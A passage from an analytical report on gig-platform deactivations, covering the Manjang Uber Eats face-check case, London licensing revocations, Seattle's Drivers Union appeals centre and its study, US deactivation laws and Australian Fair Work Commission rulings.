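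The tool also had an unplanned use that is more directly relevant to wrongful deactivations. In one dispute, a company left out a trip in Vancouver, Washington, and the union's lawyers used the trip's coordinates to show that it took place. Lawyers with a complete set of trips can check the company's version without waiting for it to disclose more. But the tool only copies what a platform makes available through the driver's account, so it can show where a driver went and what he earned, but not which flag led to the block or whether anyone reviewed it.

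Connecting an account also worried some drivers, because Uber sometimes emailed a security warning about the new login. One driver in Seattle received a warning that gave the location as Chicago and was afraid of being locked out. The fear was reasonable, since Abdifatah Abdalla, in the Amsterdam default case, had lost his account because of login attempts from two distant places.

The study was a short trial of FareShare as office software. It went well when the data arrived, but when the data didn't arrive, the lawyers couldn't fix the problem themselves and sometimes stopped using the tool for that case. The study didn't test whether FareShare helped more drivers win or increased their payments.

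### Pa Edrissa Manjang's selfies

Workers can collect a lot of data and still not know who decided to block them. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 gig workers in India and 21 other people who know the industry. The workers generally believed that people at the company controlled decisions about their work, although software handled much of the decision-making. Some of the other interviewees described deactivations without due process, but the interviews can't show how often this happened. The researchers recommend that workers start pooling complaints and evidence.

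Pa Edrissa Manjang, a British courier, seems to have made the opposite mistake. Manjang, who is Black, had delivered for Uber Eats since November 2019. On the evening of 30 April 2021, Uber emailed him that it had permanently suspended him for sharing his account. Less than three hours later, it told him in another message that he had failed a photo check. Manjang replied that the algorithm appeared to be racist and asked for a person to look at his photos. Uber answered that there had been "continued mismatches", and a support agent called Ken told him the decision stood.

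Manjang sued for race discrimination. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission and the drivers' union ADCU paid for the case, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*.

Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022) sets out Uber's defence, which gave a very different explanation. Manjang had completed 43 selfie checks between September 2020 and April 2021. Couriers could choose whether software or people compared the photos. He passed all 36 checks for which he chose software and failed one of the seven for which he chose people, on 1 December 2020, when Uber's reviewers decided the selfie wasn't of him. Uber allows couriers to use a registered substitute, so it asked him to register one. When he didn't, it recorded a failed check.

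In late April, Uber's software detected four login attempts whose timing and location suggested that more than one person was using the account. Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2023) describes the rule Uber then applied, which it called "McFly" and under which four such events plus one past failure in a human check led to deactivation.

Uber later recovered the December selfie and concluded that, although the image was dark, it "likely did match" his profile photo. By Uber's account, then, its human reviewers had probably made the original mistake, and its software acted on that mistake five months later.

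That version of events relies on Uber's records, which Manjang's lawyers argued were incomplete because they left out selfies the system had rejected before any comparison. Uber's witness said those photos were merely unclear and had no effect on Manjang's account. The judge called the records "only one piece of the puzzle" and left the question for a full trial.

The number of checks matters too. If a check wrongly fails an honest courier with probability *f*, and each check is independent, the chance of at least one failure in 43 checks is:

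1 − (1 − *f*)⁴³

Even if each check were 99% accurate, about 35% of honest couriers would fail at least once. At the time, Uber treated a second failed check as grounds for deactivation no matter how long ago the first was, and the McFly rule used old failures in a similar way. A platform that checks people this often needs to let old failures expire, or at least look at the photo again before relying on an old failure.

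### What Uber counted as human review

Uber argued that the deactivation wasn't fully automated, because a person had checked the photo or the courier could have asked for a person to check it. This argument is weak because the reviewers in December had judged a single photo and couldn't have considered later login attempts. In a preliminary 2023 ruling, the judge described the decision to deactivate the courier as automated, but she made no final findings.

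In 2021 Uber had said that its process ensured "a minimum of two manual human reviews" before any decision to remove a driver, according to Computer Weekly's *TfL under fire for relying on Uber facial-verification data in licensing decisions* (2021). Uber required at least two of three specialists to agree that a selfie didn't match, so the December check might technically satisfy that promise. But most people would expect the reviewers to examine the reason for the removal.

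The reviews after the block were no better. Manjang asked for a person and reached support agents, but they couldn't see the records of his photo checks. They passed his complaint to a second support team, and neither team sent it to the specialists who could have investigated. Uber attributed this to human error. It couldn't establish what review, if any, Ken's message was based on.

Uber restored the account on 16 September 2021, after 139 days, and didn't tell him. He had already begun the conciliation process that comes before a tribunal claim. Uber said it couldn't view the December selfie at that point for privacy reasons, so it couldn't confirm the failed check. It withheld further details of the decision, saying they were legally privileged. It also said press reports about his planned lawsuit had prompted it to investigate the case more closely.

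Manjang's most useful evidence was probably the messages on his phone. Uber asked the tribunal to dismiss the claim because its records showed that he had never failed a computer check. The judge refused in 2022 and again in 2023, partly because Uber had given Manjang inconsistent reasons at the time. The messages helped the case continue long enough for Uber to disclose more. It produced the photo records after he filed his claim, and it revealed the McFly rule only after the first hearing, in May 2022. Workers could not have discovered that rule from data they held themselves.

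The two sides settled in 2024, before a trial listed for that November, so the tribunal never ruled on whether the checks were discriminatory. According to ADCU, James Farrar, the director of Worker Info Exchange, said after the 2022 ruling that the technology had misidentified Manjang and that Uber had singled him out for extra checks because of his ethnicity. The tribunal's judgments establish neither claim. Silicon UK's *Ex-Driver Sues Uber Eats Over ‘Racist’ Facial Recognition System* reported Uber's statement that automated facial verification "was not the reason" Manjang lost access. Uber's records are consistent with that statement, but a wrongly failed photo check was one of the two grounds for the block.

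His suspicion of the software had some basis. Computer Weekly cites 2018 research that found Microsoft's face software, which Uber used, had much higher error rates for women and people with darker skin. But that research tested how well the software guessed a person's gender, which is a different task from comparing two photos. Testing Uber's checks for bias would require the results, including those from human reviewers, for a large sample of couriers of different ethnicities. Manjang's lawyers asked Uber for its pass rates in February 2022, but Uber maintained that it had no duty to disclose documents at that stage.

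### When an accusation reached the licensing authority

Uber reported dismissed London drivers to the city's licensing authority, Transport for London (TfL). A driver who loses their TfL licence can't work for Uber's competitors either. TfL could have acted as an independent check on Uber's accusations, but in several cases it revoked the licence immediately and left the driver to appeal to a magistrate.

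Computer Weekly describes a case from July 2021 in which a driver had failed a face check while delivering for Uber Eats. Uber closed both his courier and driver accounts, and TfL revoked his licence for identity fraud without doing its own investigation. The magistrates ordered TfL to reinstate the licence and pay the driver's legal costs, which courts rarely require of a licensing authority. They called TfL's decision "perverse and unreasonable", according to notes by the driver's solicitor, who is not a neutral source. The order itself is stronger evidence, as is the similar ruling that restored Abdalla's licence after the court found that "no investigation has taken place".

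The union had by then identified seven other cases in which drivers lost their jobs and faced action against their licences. ADCU's *Uber under pressure over facial recognition checks for drivers* describes these as failures of "facial recognition and other identity checks", so some may not have been errors by the face software. Another 14 Uber Eats couriers gave a Wired journalist evidence that the technology hadn't recognised them. An isolated glitch is unlikely to explain all these cases, but nobody knows how many drivers passed without trouble or how many impostors the checks caught.

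TfL had reason to worry about impostors, because in 2019 it found that unauthorised drivers had used other people's Uber accounts for at least 14,000 trips. But the union and two campaign groups pointed out in a letter to London's mayor that TfL's evidence identified only 21 of 90,000 drivers as having shared their accounts. If that was close to the true number, even a very accurate check would mostly flag honest drivers. For example, a check that caught all 21 and wrongly failed one honest driver in a thousand would flag about 90 innocent drivers, or four in five of those flagged. The true number may have been much higher, since TfL could count only the account sharers it found. Still, with so few known cases, TfL should have investigated before treating a failed check as proof of fraud.

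The magistrates could correct TfL's decisions but not Uber's, so a driver who won back his licence could still be locked out of the app.

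## What happened when US drivers got representation and neutral arbitration?

In Seattle, drivers could challenge the platform's own decision, which London's magistrates had no power to reverse. A city ordinance that took effect on 1 July 2021 let Uber and Lyft drivers take a deactivation to a neutral arbitrator, who heard both sides and decided the dispute. *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023), a University of Washington study of the system, reports that no other US law had given ride-hailing drivers this right. Under a contract with the city, the Drivers Union ran a resolution centre that represented drivers free of charge until January 2023, when a statewide system replaced it.

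### Who came to the centre

The Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report* to the city describes the union's first six months. Its legal team had two full-time lawyers, two part-time lawyers and two paralegals, and the staff, many of them current or former drivers, worked in 14 languages. They looked for deactivated drivers at airport waiting areas, petrol stations, mosques and churches, and in WhatsApp groups. A representative then collected the driver's documents, found out why the company had blocked the account and tried to settle the matter informally.

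The union represented 479 drivers in that period. It published the grounds as percentages, which convert to these approximate numbers:

| Ground for the deactivation | Share | Drivers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Background check | 27.4% | 131 |
| Customer complaint | 27.4% | 131 |
| Documents | 18.2% | 87 |
| Breach of terms or community guidelines | 11.1% | 53 |
| Other | 9.0% | 43 |
| Star rating | 5.6% | 27 |
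| Alleged fraud | 0.6% | 3 |
| Alleged safety violation | 0.4% | 2 |
| Duplicate account | 0.2% | 1 |
| Alleged sexual assault | 0.2% | 1 |

Only about three of the 479 drivers were accused of fraud, the issue in the Amsterdam lawsuits. Seattle's record therefore provides useful evidence about paperwork, background checks and complaints, but very little about fraud-detection software. The table's labels are also unreliable. It lists one driver under sexual assault, but the union counted about 15 accused of sexual or violent misconduct, so most of those must be listed under other headings, probably as customer complaints.

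Many of these blocks began with a record that was technically accurate but misleading, commonly a driving record that listed an accident the driver hadn't caused. Other drivers had stopped working during the pandemic and were blocked when they returned with expired permits. King County, which issues the permits, had effectively stopped processing them for four months. The platforms' software may have read the expiration dates correctly, and the law may have required the block, but the drivers couldn't renew their permits however quickly they applied. The union helped secure a temporary halt to permit enforcement at the airport, which one driver's appeal could not have achieved.

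### Three cases from the union's files

A Gambian couple bought a new car for $50,000 so they could drive in shifts. The platform then deactivated the account for "fraudulent documents". A mechanic had written the model year on the inspection form as 2021 instead of 2022. The couple uploaded a corrected form and explained the mistake in an internal appeal, but the company replied that its decision was final. A union representative then documented the error and raised it with the company informally. The company restored the account and apologised.

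The couple had already sent the company the document that cleared them, which is good evidence that the internal appeal failed. The accusation was false, but fraud software may have had little to do with it. A mechanic made the original mistake, and whoever handled the appeal didn't correct it.

In another case, a driver from Afghanistan lost his account without an explanation and couldn't get a clear answer from the company. The union's lawyers learned that the decision was based on a driving incident on a particular midweek date. Once he had the date, he won by proving that he had been driving only at weekends.

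A driver from Somalia spent five months calling customer service before the company told him he had lost his account because of customer complaints. When the union asked, it learned that the real reason was a problem with a document. He could never have won an appeal against the complaints, since they weren't the reason for the block.

The union chose these cases to show the city what its funding had achieved, so they are probably among the union's best. The union also found that the companies gave less information over time, often citing only a "violation of community guidelines" with no date or incident, so its lawyers had to spend longer on each case.

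### What the University of Washington study found

*Deactivation with and without Representation*, by Schwartz and colleagues, covers the centre's whole existence, from July 2021 to the end of January 2023. They surveyed 134 drivers, held focus groups with 16 and analysed about 1,420 case files. It was the first study of app-based deactivations to use verified data. The case files make its evidence stronger than that of the surveys in California, Texas and New York, which relied on drivers' own accounts.

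About 80% of the drivers the union assisted got their accounts back (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023, *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*). Rao and colleagues cited this figure as a sign that deactivations are largely arbitrary. Over half of the cases involved minor matters, such as an expired licence, a scanned copy submitted instead of an original, or a false result in an automated background check. About 44% involved passenger or vehicle safety, including complaints, reports of reckless driving and refusals to carry a passenger with a service animal.

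It would be easy to conclude that the union mostly helped people to renew their paperwork, but the numbers don't allow that. Suppose that the 80% applies to all the cases, and that every case outside the safety group ended in reinstatement. In every 100 cases, 56 would then be minor ones that succeeded, leaving 24 successes among the 44 safety cases:

(80 − 56) ÷ 44 ≈ 55%

At least 55% of the drivers in safety cases must therefore have returned, and more if any of the minor cases failed. Platforms had considered these drivers risky enough to remove, but let most of them back once they had a representative. This suggests that the companies either couldn't support many of their safety decisions or didn't think them worth defending, though it doesn't establish that the drivers were innocent.

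One explanation came from the focus groups, where many drivers said they had lost access over complaints that passengers had invented or had made in retaliation or out of racial bias. The researchers could not confirm this from 16 drivers' accounts. They also found that fear of deactivation discouraged drivers from reporting unsafe conditions, so a strict policy meant to protect passengers could leave some dangers on the road unreported.

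If the 80% held for all 1,420 Seattle cases, about 1,140 drivers returned in 19 months. According to city data that Walk-Morris reported, roughly as many returned in Chicago in seven and a half years, although platforms there had removed more than 30,000 drivers. The comparison is crude because Chicago's figures may leave out deactivations for brief paperwork lapses, which made up much of Seattle's caseload. Even so, it is hard to believe that so few of Chicago's drivers deserved reinstatement.

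### A median of 111 days

Drivers who eventually returned went a median of 111 days without access. At $150 a day, the driver in the earlier back-pay example would lose $16,650 in that time. In the survey, 87% of drivers relied on ride-hailing income for basic needs, so many would have had trouble waiting that long even if they were sure to win.

Arbitrators and lawyers may not have caused most of the delay. Some drivers had lost their accounts before the ordinance existed, and the union expected a long backlog when the centre opened. Others took months to hear about the centre or waited for King County to process a permit. The delays explain why the union reported only 140 reactivated accounts by the end of 2021, or 29% of the drivers it had represented. Many of the other cases were probably still open.

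Anwar Abdella waited much longer than the median. He had driven for Uber for nearly ten years when, he told Yoon-Hendricks, a drunk passenger vomited in his car, and the passenger and her friend attacked him while he was photographing the damage. He drove off without them, and they called the police. Officers found that he wasn't at fault and soon dropped the case, but Uber had already deactivated him, in September 2022, and did not respond to his requests. With the centre's help, he got an answer the following March. Uber restored his account in August 2023, about 11 months after deactivating it, but he couldn't work until it had processed his updated documents.

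Abdella still had some income because he also drove for Lyft, which he compared to working part-time. The police had cleared him almost immediately, so a reviewer who asked about the outcome could have settled the safety question in a day.

### Lyft's and Uber's objections

Lyft said the study had a "flawed methodology" because it looked only at the centre's cases and ignored the other ways drivers could request a review. This is a serious objection to using the study to measure how platforms treat drivers in general, because drivers who resolved a problem through Lyft's support staff would not appear in the centre's files. The objection is much weaker against the finding about drivers who did use the centre. If the companies' own reviews worked well, few drivers with a good case should have needed a union lawyer.

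Uber said that humans controlled its "rigorous evaluation process" and that safety regulations forced it to restrict drivers whose documents weren't in order. The point about documents is fair, and it means that many of the centre's successes didn't correct a mistake by Uber. But if people reviewed the cases that the companies later reversed, they missed the errors or lacked the information to see them.

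The union's role also calls for some caution. It ran the centre, represented the drivers and helped the researchers recruit people for the telephone survey and focus groups, and it had an obvious interest in the centre looking successful. However, the university and the think tank New America paid for the study, not the union. The union would also find it hard to exaggerate whether an account is active, so its involvement is a bigger problem for the drivers' opinions than for the 80% figure.

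### Was it the lawyer or the arbitrator?

Drivers in Seattle got a representative who spoke their language, help with their documents, someone who could get answers from the company, and the right to go to an arbitrator. The 80% combines the effects of all of these. It also includes drivers who would have returned anyway, for example because their new permit arrived. Because help was not randomly assigned, the drivers who sought it may have had stronger cases or more determination than those who gave up. The union also judged which deactivations were "unwarranted", counting 560 in 2021, so it may have put most of its effort into cases it expected to win.

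The union's examples suggest that representation did much of the work, since at least the Gambian couple's case ended without an arbitrator. But the right to arbitration could still have mattered, because it made ignoring the union expensive. Let *q* be the chance that an arbitrator would reinstate the driver, *c* the company's cost of fighting the case, and *v* the value to the company of keeping this driver off the platform. Fighting is worthwhile for the company only if:

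(1 − *q*) × *v* > *c*

Suppose fighting a case costs the company $2,000 and it has an even chance of winning. It should then settle unless keeping the driver off the platform is worth more than $4,000 to it. That value, *v*, is close to zero for a driver with an old permit problem, so the company will settle. It may be very large for a driver accused of assault, because an assault after reinstatement could lead to a lawsuit and bad publicity. Cheap arbitration therefore works best where the company doesn't much care who wins. An innocent driver facing a serious accusation would more often need the arbitrator to rule.

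A city could quite easily separate the effect of representation from that of neutral arbitration. When a centre has more drivers than it can represent, it could choose by lottery who gets a lawyer and let the others go to arbitration alone. If both groups did equally well, the arbitrator would account for most of the drivers' success. If the unrepresented drivers mostly lost or never filed, a right to arbitration without representation would be worth little.

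### Why drivers of colour returned more often

The researchers found that the platforms deactivated drivers of colour and white drivers at similar rates, but drivers of colour got their accounts back more often. They concluded that the platforms were deactivating drivers of colour more often than white drivers for problems that could be resolved. If so, bias would show up in the quality of the decisions, because the platforms would be deactivating drivers of colour on weaker grounds.

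There is another plausible explanation. Drivers of colour made up about 74% of Seattle's licensed ride-hailing drivers, according to the study, but nine in ten of the drivers whom the union served in 2021. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a driver of colour was about three times as likely as a white driver to use the union's services:

(90 ÷ 74) ÷ (10 ÷ 26) ≈ 3.2

That is unsurprising, since most of the union's clients were immigrants and it did its outreach in their languages and communities. A white driver who spoke fluent English might fix an expired document through customer support and go to the union only with a difficult case, while an immigrant driver might need the union's help with both. Drivers of colour would then win more often at the centre even if the platforms had handled everyone's file the same way.

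The union's figure covers all its services, so the ratio for deactivation cases could be lower. To choose between the two explanations, researchers would need to compare drivers with the same kind of problem, including those who never contacted the union. Either explanation reflects badly on the companies' internal appeals. Even if the second is right, those appeals weren't working for drivers who struggled with English.

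### Washington's statewide system

Washington State moved these cases into a statewide system under House Bill 2076, a 2022 law that Uber, Lyft and the Drivers Union all supported. The union now runs the state's Driver Resource Center, which represents drivers in appeals. Uber was the first company to sign an agreement on how appeals would work. The agreement affected about 35,000 drivers, according to GeekWire's *Uber inks first-in-the-nation deal with Washington state for driver appeal process*.

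A driver can appeal after losing access for at least three days in a row. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries set out the steps when it announced the agreement:

1. Uber must answer a driver's request for information about the deactivation within two weeks.
2. The centre and Uber try to settle the appeal informally within 30 days.
3. If they fail, a formal process begins in which Uber must show just cause, meaning a fair reason that it can prove, and a third party can resolve the dispute.
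4. The driver can recover lost earnings for a wrongful deactivation.

The deadline for information addresses the union's complaint about vague notices. The 30-day limit should shorten the wait in simple cases, and Uber has a reason to resolve harder ones promptly because it may have to pay lost earnings.

The notice to the driver may matter even more. The company must state the reason for the block, the internal policy the driver broke, and when the block will end or that it is permanent. It must also give the centre's contact details and explain that the driver may have a right to be represented. In Seattle, the Gambian couple heard about the union through their community and the Somali driver through a friend. Putting a phone number in every notice is an easy way to reach drivers who would otherwise never appeal.

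The state system has a large gap, though, because drivers can't appeal deactivations related to allegations of discrimination, harassment, physical or sexual assault, or deliberate fraud. The company and the centre can also agree to exclude other categories. The department's announcement lists driving under the influence among the exclusions, but its page for drivers excludes it only while the company is actively investigating, for up to ten business days.

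The exclusions make some sense for assault, where an appeal might require a victim to give evidence. But an allegation is enough to trigger them, so innocent drivers also lose the right to appeal. These accusations also do the most damage to drivers. In 2021, about 14% of the drivers the union represented faced an allegation of egregious misconduct, and many of them might have no appeal today.

The exclusion for fraud is harder to defend. A mechanic's mistake led the company to accuse the Gambian couple of submitting fraudulent documents, yet a company could argue today that the accusation puts their case outside the system. All four drivers in the contested Amsterdam case would face the same obstacle. A platform's fraud software can make the same error about thousands of people, and Washington's arbitrators may never see those cases. A better rule would let an arbitrator decide whether there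 is enough evidence of fraud for the exclusion to apply.

There appears to be no public count of appeals or reinstatements under the state system, so outsiders can't compare it with the 80% and the 111 days in Seattle. The trial of the lost-wages tool had 122 users, which suggests that the union still has a lot of work.

Colorado gives the companies a larger role, since Uber itself decides its drivers' appeals there. The state's required reports on deactivations could show how many drivers lost their accounts and never sought help, a number the Seattle study lacked. They will be much more useful if the companies also have to report how many drivers appealed, on what grounds and with what result.

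### Seattle's law for delivery workers

Seattle has since extended protection to couriers and other app-based workers through an ordinance that the city council passed in 2023 and that took effect on 1 January 2025. Besides the 14 days' warning described earlier, it gives workers more opportunities to understand and appeal a deactivation, according to Kroman's *Judge allows Seattle driver deactivation law to go into effect*.

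Until the end of May 2027, however, the city can enforce only the law's procedural requirements. It can act against a company that sends no notice or withholds its records, but it can't yet decide whether the company had a good enough reason to deactivate the worker. For the imaginary courier with late deliveries, the city could make the platform hand over the delivery times but couldn't rule that slow restaurants were to blame. The records might still help the courier elsewhere. The City of Seattle's *App-Based Workers Guide to Deactivation Rights* includes a note on small claims court, so the city evidently expects some workers to go there.

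Uber and Instacart, a grocery delivery company, sued to stop the law. Uber argued that the law restricted its freedom of association by forcing it to keep unsafe or unreliable couriers. On 31 December 2024, the day before the law took effect, Judge Marsha Pechman refused to block it. She wrote that Uber had not shown "any likelihood of success" on its three claims, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Uber, Instacart Fail to Block Seattle Courier Deactivation Rules* (2025).

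In March 2026 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also declined to block Seattle's law. The companies asked the court to reconsider. Seattle opposed the request, arguing that the companies were trying to turn an ordinary worker protection law into a free speech case, according to Law360's *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling*.

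### New York's blocked law

New York City's law for ride-hailing drivers would have gone much further than Washington's. The council passed it in January 2026 by 46 votes to 5, overriding a veto by former mayor Eric Adams, who had warned of an expensive new bureaucracy. Uber and Lyft would have needed just cause to deactivate a driver and would normally have had to give 14 days' notice. Drivers could have challenged a deactivation through the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection or in court.

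Judge Gregory Woods blocked the law on 21 July, a week before it was due to take effect. His objection about the companies' contracts rested on the Contracts Clause of the US Constitution, under which a law that severely interferes with existing contracts must serve a broad public purpose. His order is preliminary and lasts until the court decides the lawsuits, although Wiessner (2026), in *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice*, describes it as a ruling that the law is unconstitutional. The order doesn't directly contradict the Seattle decisions, because the Ninth Circuit was considering a free-speech challenge.

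The small number of deactivations was central to the judge's view. He noted that Uber deactivated only about 1% of its drivers, according to Reason's *NYC law could force Uber and Lyft to keep dangerous drivers* (2026), an opinion piece against the law. Reason calculates that if Lyft's rate were similar, just under 900 people would be deactivated, or about 0.01% of the city's population.

The comparison with the whole population isn't very informative, because almost any rule for a single occupation would look trivial by that standard. The law could also be seen as protecting every driver who might lose an account, not only those who do. Few employees lose their jobs unfairly in a given year, but a law against unfair dismissal still affects how employers treat the rest. Still, the judge had to weigh the law's benefits against a severe change to the companies' contracts, and nobody could tell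 him how many of the 900 deactivations were wrongful.

Reason has a stronger point about cost. The city planned a $73.4 million office with hundreds of staff to enforce the law. Spread over 900 deactivations, that would be about $82,000 each. But the law also covered deactivations since 2019, so the office might have faced seven years' worth, or about 6,300 at the same rate. That would be roughly $12,000 each. Seattle's centre represented 479 drivers in six months with six legal staff, plus field representatives and help from the Teamsters union. Even allowing for harder cases, New York could probably have started with a much smaller office.

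Uber also argued that the law would keep dangerous drivers on the road during the 14-day notice period. Reason supports this by claiming that the exception for egregious conduct covers only "imminent danger to other persons". But the summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 276* (2024) lists the broader exceptions mentioned earlier, which would allow immediate deactivation based on an allegation of such misconduct. On that reading, the notice period would mostly have applied to less urgent cases, such as low ratings.

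The part of the law that applied retroactively to 2019 is harder to justify. Wiessner reports that the companies might have had to reinstate drivers solely because those drivers hadn't received notice, which no law required at the time. Some of them would have been innocent, but others would have done what the platform accused them of. A new hearing for each driver would have taken longer but put fewer guilty drivers back on the road.

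The block was still in place in November 2026, when Lebowitz reported on a dispute over Local Law 34, a separate New York law for delivery workers. It would require 120 days' notice before a permanent deactivation, a stated reason, milder penalties first and an independent appeals process. Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued on 28 October to stop it, and Amazon pointed out that a court had already blocked the "nearly identical" law for drivers.

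The companies' own figures may make that comparison less helpful to them. Instacart said it had deactivated about 5% of its workers in the past year, or around 600 of 12,000. Amazon put its rate at 2.9% of about 73,400 workers, or about 2,100. The combined total is around three times Reason's estimate for Uber and Lyft, so a court might find it harder to call the affected group narrow.

In their complaint, the companies also object to having to explain their decisions, making the familiar argument that details could identify customers or help fraudsters. The Afghan driver in Seattle used one such detail, the date of the incident, to clear his name. The law is due to take effect in January 2027 unless the court blocks it.

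## What has an outside tribunal with power to reinstate found?

Washington State's appeals system excludes allegations of assault, harassment and deliberate fraud, but Australia's national employment tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, hears those cases too. Since 26 February 2025, it has been able to order a platform to restore a worker's account. Its written rulings describe what the customer alleged, what the platform told the worker and what evidence the platform brought to the hearing.

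### Who can apply

The scheme protects "employee-like workers", a legal category for platform contractors who do most of the work themselves. They must meet at least two further conditions, such as having little bargaining power, earning no more than a comparable employee or having little say over how they work. According to the Fair Work Commission's *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), the worker must also have used the platform regularly for at least six months and earned less than the contractor high income threshold. Workers must apply within 21 days of the deactivation, though the tribunal can extend the deadline in exceptional circumstances.

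The six-month rule can be harsh on new drivers, who have no protection under the scheme when a single bad score affects their average rating most. *Application by the Applicant* (2026), published by FairWork Mate, a website that summarises Australian employment rulings, describes a driver who started with Uber on 8 November 2025 and lost his account on 3 May 2026. He was five days short of six months, so the tribunal couldn't consider whether Uber had treated him fairly.

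In FairWork Mate's *2025 FWC 1578* (2025), an Uber Eats courier lost because he hadn't worked regularly for six months. Another FairWork Mate summary covers a driver whose account Uber had closed in 2020, long before the scheme began.

### What the platform has to do

The platform's duties are in the Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code. They apply in this order:

1. The platform warns the worker in writing, with enough detail for a reasonable person to understand the problem. It can skip the warning if it reasonably believes that the conduct justifies an immediate suspension.
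2. It sends a preliminary deactivation notice, which gives the reason and a period for responding.
3. The worker can reply and ask to talk to a representative. The platform must make one available within a reasonable time.
4. A human representative considers the reply, and the platform makes any further enquiries that the reply reasonably calls for.
5. The platform sends a final notice with its reason. It can remove the worker only for a valid reason that it has reasonable grounds to consider established.

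Unlike the safeguards in Article 22, the Australian Code requires a person to consider the worker's answer before the platform permanently removes them. The platform can still suspend the worker in the meantime. A suspension of up to seven business days isn't unfair if the platform reasonably believes it is necessary for safety or to investigate a safety risk, or believes that the worker was dishonest or broke licensing rules.

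The explanatory statement on the Federal Register of Legislation (2024) calls the Code "integral" to the tribunal's decisions. A worker wins only if the platform broke the Code and the deactivation was unfair. A platform that followed the Code therefore wins if it had reasonable grounds for believing the accusation, even if the accusation was false.

A platform that broke the Code must prove that the conduct probably happened, and a reasonable belief that it did is no longer enough. The tribunal expects better evidence for more serious accusations, under a principle from the 1930s High Court case *Briginshaw*.

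There is also an exception for serious misconduct, which includes sexual harassment and conduct that puts someone at serious and imminent risk. The platform has to prove that the misconduct occurred. If it does, the Code doesn't apply and the tribunal can't find the deactivation unfair.

### Five complaints against Sajid Warraich

Sajid Warraich had completed about 7,000 trips when Uber deactivated him in June 2025 for discriminating against riders. According to the Fair Work Commission's *Sajid Saleem Warraich v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd Trading AS Uber* (2025), Uber had received five complaints about him since December 2022. He first saw the complaints during the tribunal case.

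The first rider wrote that Warraich had left her and her friend in the rain with a baby. Later riders accused him of making sexist comments, saying "I hate Chinese", making a rude gesture and driving away after seeing a rider's ethnicity. Warraich denied all of it. He said the first rider had demanded two stops that weren't in the app, threatened to make a false report and tried to slap him. He had given Uber much the same account that morning.

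Uber blocked Warraich for two days over the second complaint and then restored his account. It told him it had resolved the fourth. After the fifth, on 24 May 2025, it suspended him again. Its message mentioned a report from a recent rider but gave no date or details of the trip. The preliminary notice six days later cited the complaints from 2023 and 2024 but left out the one that had led to the suspension. A representative told him by phone that Uber's privacy policy prevented it from giving him more information.

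The driver had a dashcam, and its footage might have settled the matter. Commissioner Lim accepted that the driver couldn't find the right footage without knowing when the trips took place, and by the hearing he no longer had it. Uber had given him the dates of some trips, but the two in the preliminary notice were already more than six months old. He most needed to know the date and time of the latest trip while its recording might still have existed.

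Uber's only witness was its industrial relations lead, Laura Tierney, who had read the internal file but had taken no part in the decision. She said that unnamed employees had considered Warraich's reply, checked three of the riders for signs of bad-faith complaints and decided not to enquire further. None of those employees gave evidence. The Commissioner found "minimal probative evidence that humans were involved in the process at all".

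At least one person at Uber had talked to him on the phone, so this doesn't mean that software removed him. As in Amsterdam, the company had described a human review without showing what the reviewer did. The Commissioner also rejected Uber's argument that a report of racial or sexual discrimination alone should justify an immediate block.

The Commissioner accepted Warraich's account of all five trips and ordered Uber to reactivate him. His account was consistent, and he answered questions under oath, but no rider testified. Testimony from the rider at Perth Airport could have made the third complaint much harder to dismiss.

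### A driver who lost

Another Uber driver faced four complaints and lost his account on 21 September 2025. According to FairWork Mate's *the Applicant v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026), Uber had sent him warnings and preliminary notices and considered his responses before deciding. Deputy President Dean ruled in February 2026 that Uber had followed the Code and had not deactivated him unfairly.

The driver, who represented himself, appealed to a Full Bench, a larger panel of the tribunal. He brought business records that he hadn't used at the first hearing. The panel refused to admit them because he could have produced them earlier, and it found no significant error in the original ruling. It also agreed with the Deputy President that evidence about his finances was irrelevant to a deactivation over his conduct.

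FairWork Mate does not say what the four customers alleged or how Uber proved that staff had considered the driver's replies. By its account, the case differed from Warraich's mainly in procedure. The driver could have been innocent of some of the complaints and still lost, because Uber needed only reasonable grounds once it had followed the Code.

Other drivers lost their cases after more specific accusations. FairWork Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026) covers a man whom two riders accused of seeking payment outside the app. Two strangers are unlikely to invent the same unusual request, so their complaints are better evidence than two unrelated ones would be. A FairWork Mate summary with the same title covers a driver whom Uber removed after three complaints about his driving. Uber relied partly on evidence from Tierney, so it can win with a witness from outside the review team.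 Another summary covers a driver with over 16,000 trips whom Uber removed over reports of substance abuse.

### One complaint proved, one not

Platforms can prove a complaint without bringing the customer to the hearing. In the Fair Work Commission's *Zeeshan Aslam Khan v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026), an Uber Eats customer reported in August 2024 that Khan offered $100 for a kiss and refused to leave. Uber asked for more details and received a second message consistent with the first. Uber's trip data showed he was at the address for just over five minutes, which an Uber manager called quite uncommon.

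Khan denied the accusation. Commissioner Sloan had misgivings because the customer hadn't testified, but concluded "very much on balance" that it was true. Uber had responded to that complaint at the time by warning Khan and restoring his account.

In July 2025 a second customer, a woman, wrote that Khan had asked whether she was alone at 1 am and wanted her Snapchat details. Uber told Khan the date of the delivery and that a customer had found his personal questions uncomfortable, but wouldn't say whether the customer was a woman. Khan guessed which delivery it was and described a man who had seemed drunk. Anyone comparing his answer with the complaint could have seen that he was talking about somebody else.

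Uber restored Khan's account just after midnight on 20 July, then suspended it again that afternoon and told him he might lose it permanently. The manager explained that separate teams had made the two decisions. The Commissioner found the second complaint unproved because Uber had only a single message and no evidence that it had seriously tried to check it. Even if true, the complaint wouldn't have justified removing him. Uber therefore had to take Khan back, although it had proved the more serious accusation.

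Uber had also checked both customers for what it calls "fraudulent indicators". Its system flags customers who have made many complaints to get refunds, and staff look for a history of similar reports. This check can catch repeat offenders, but the Commissioner pointed out that everyone who makes false complaints has to make a first one.

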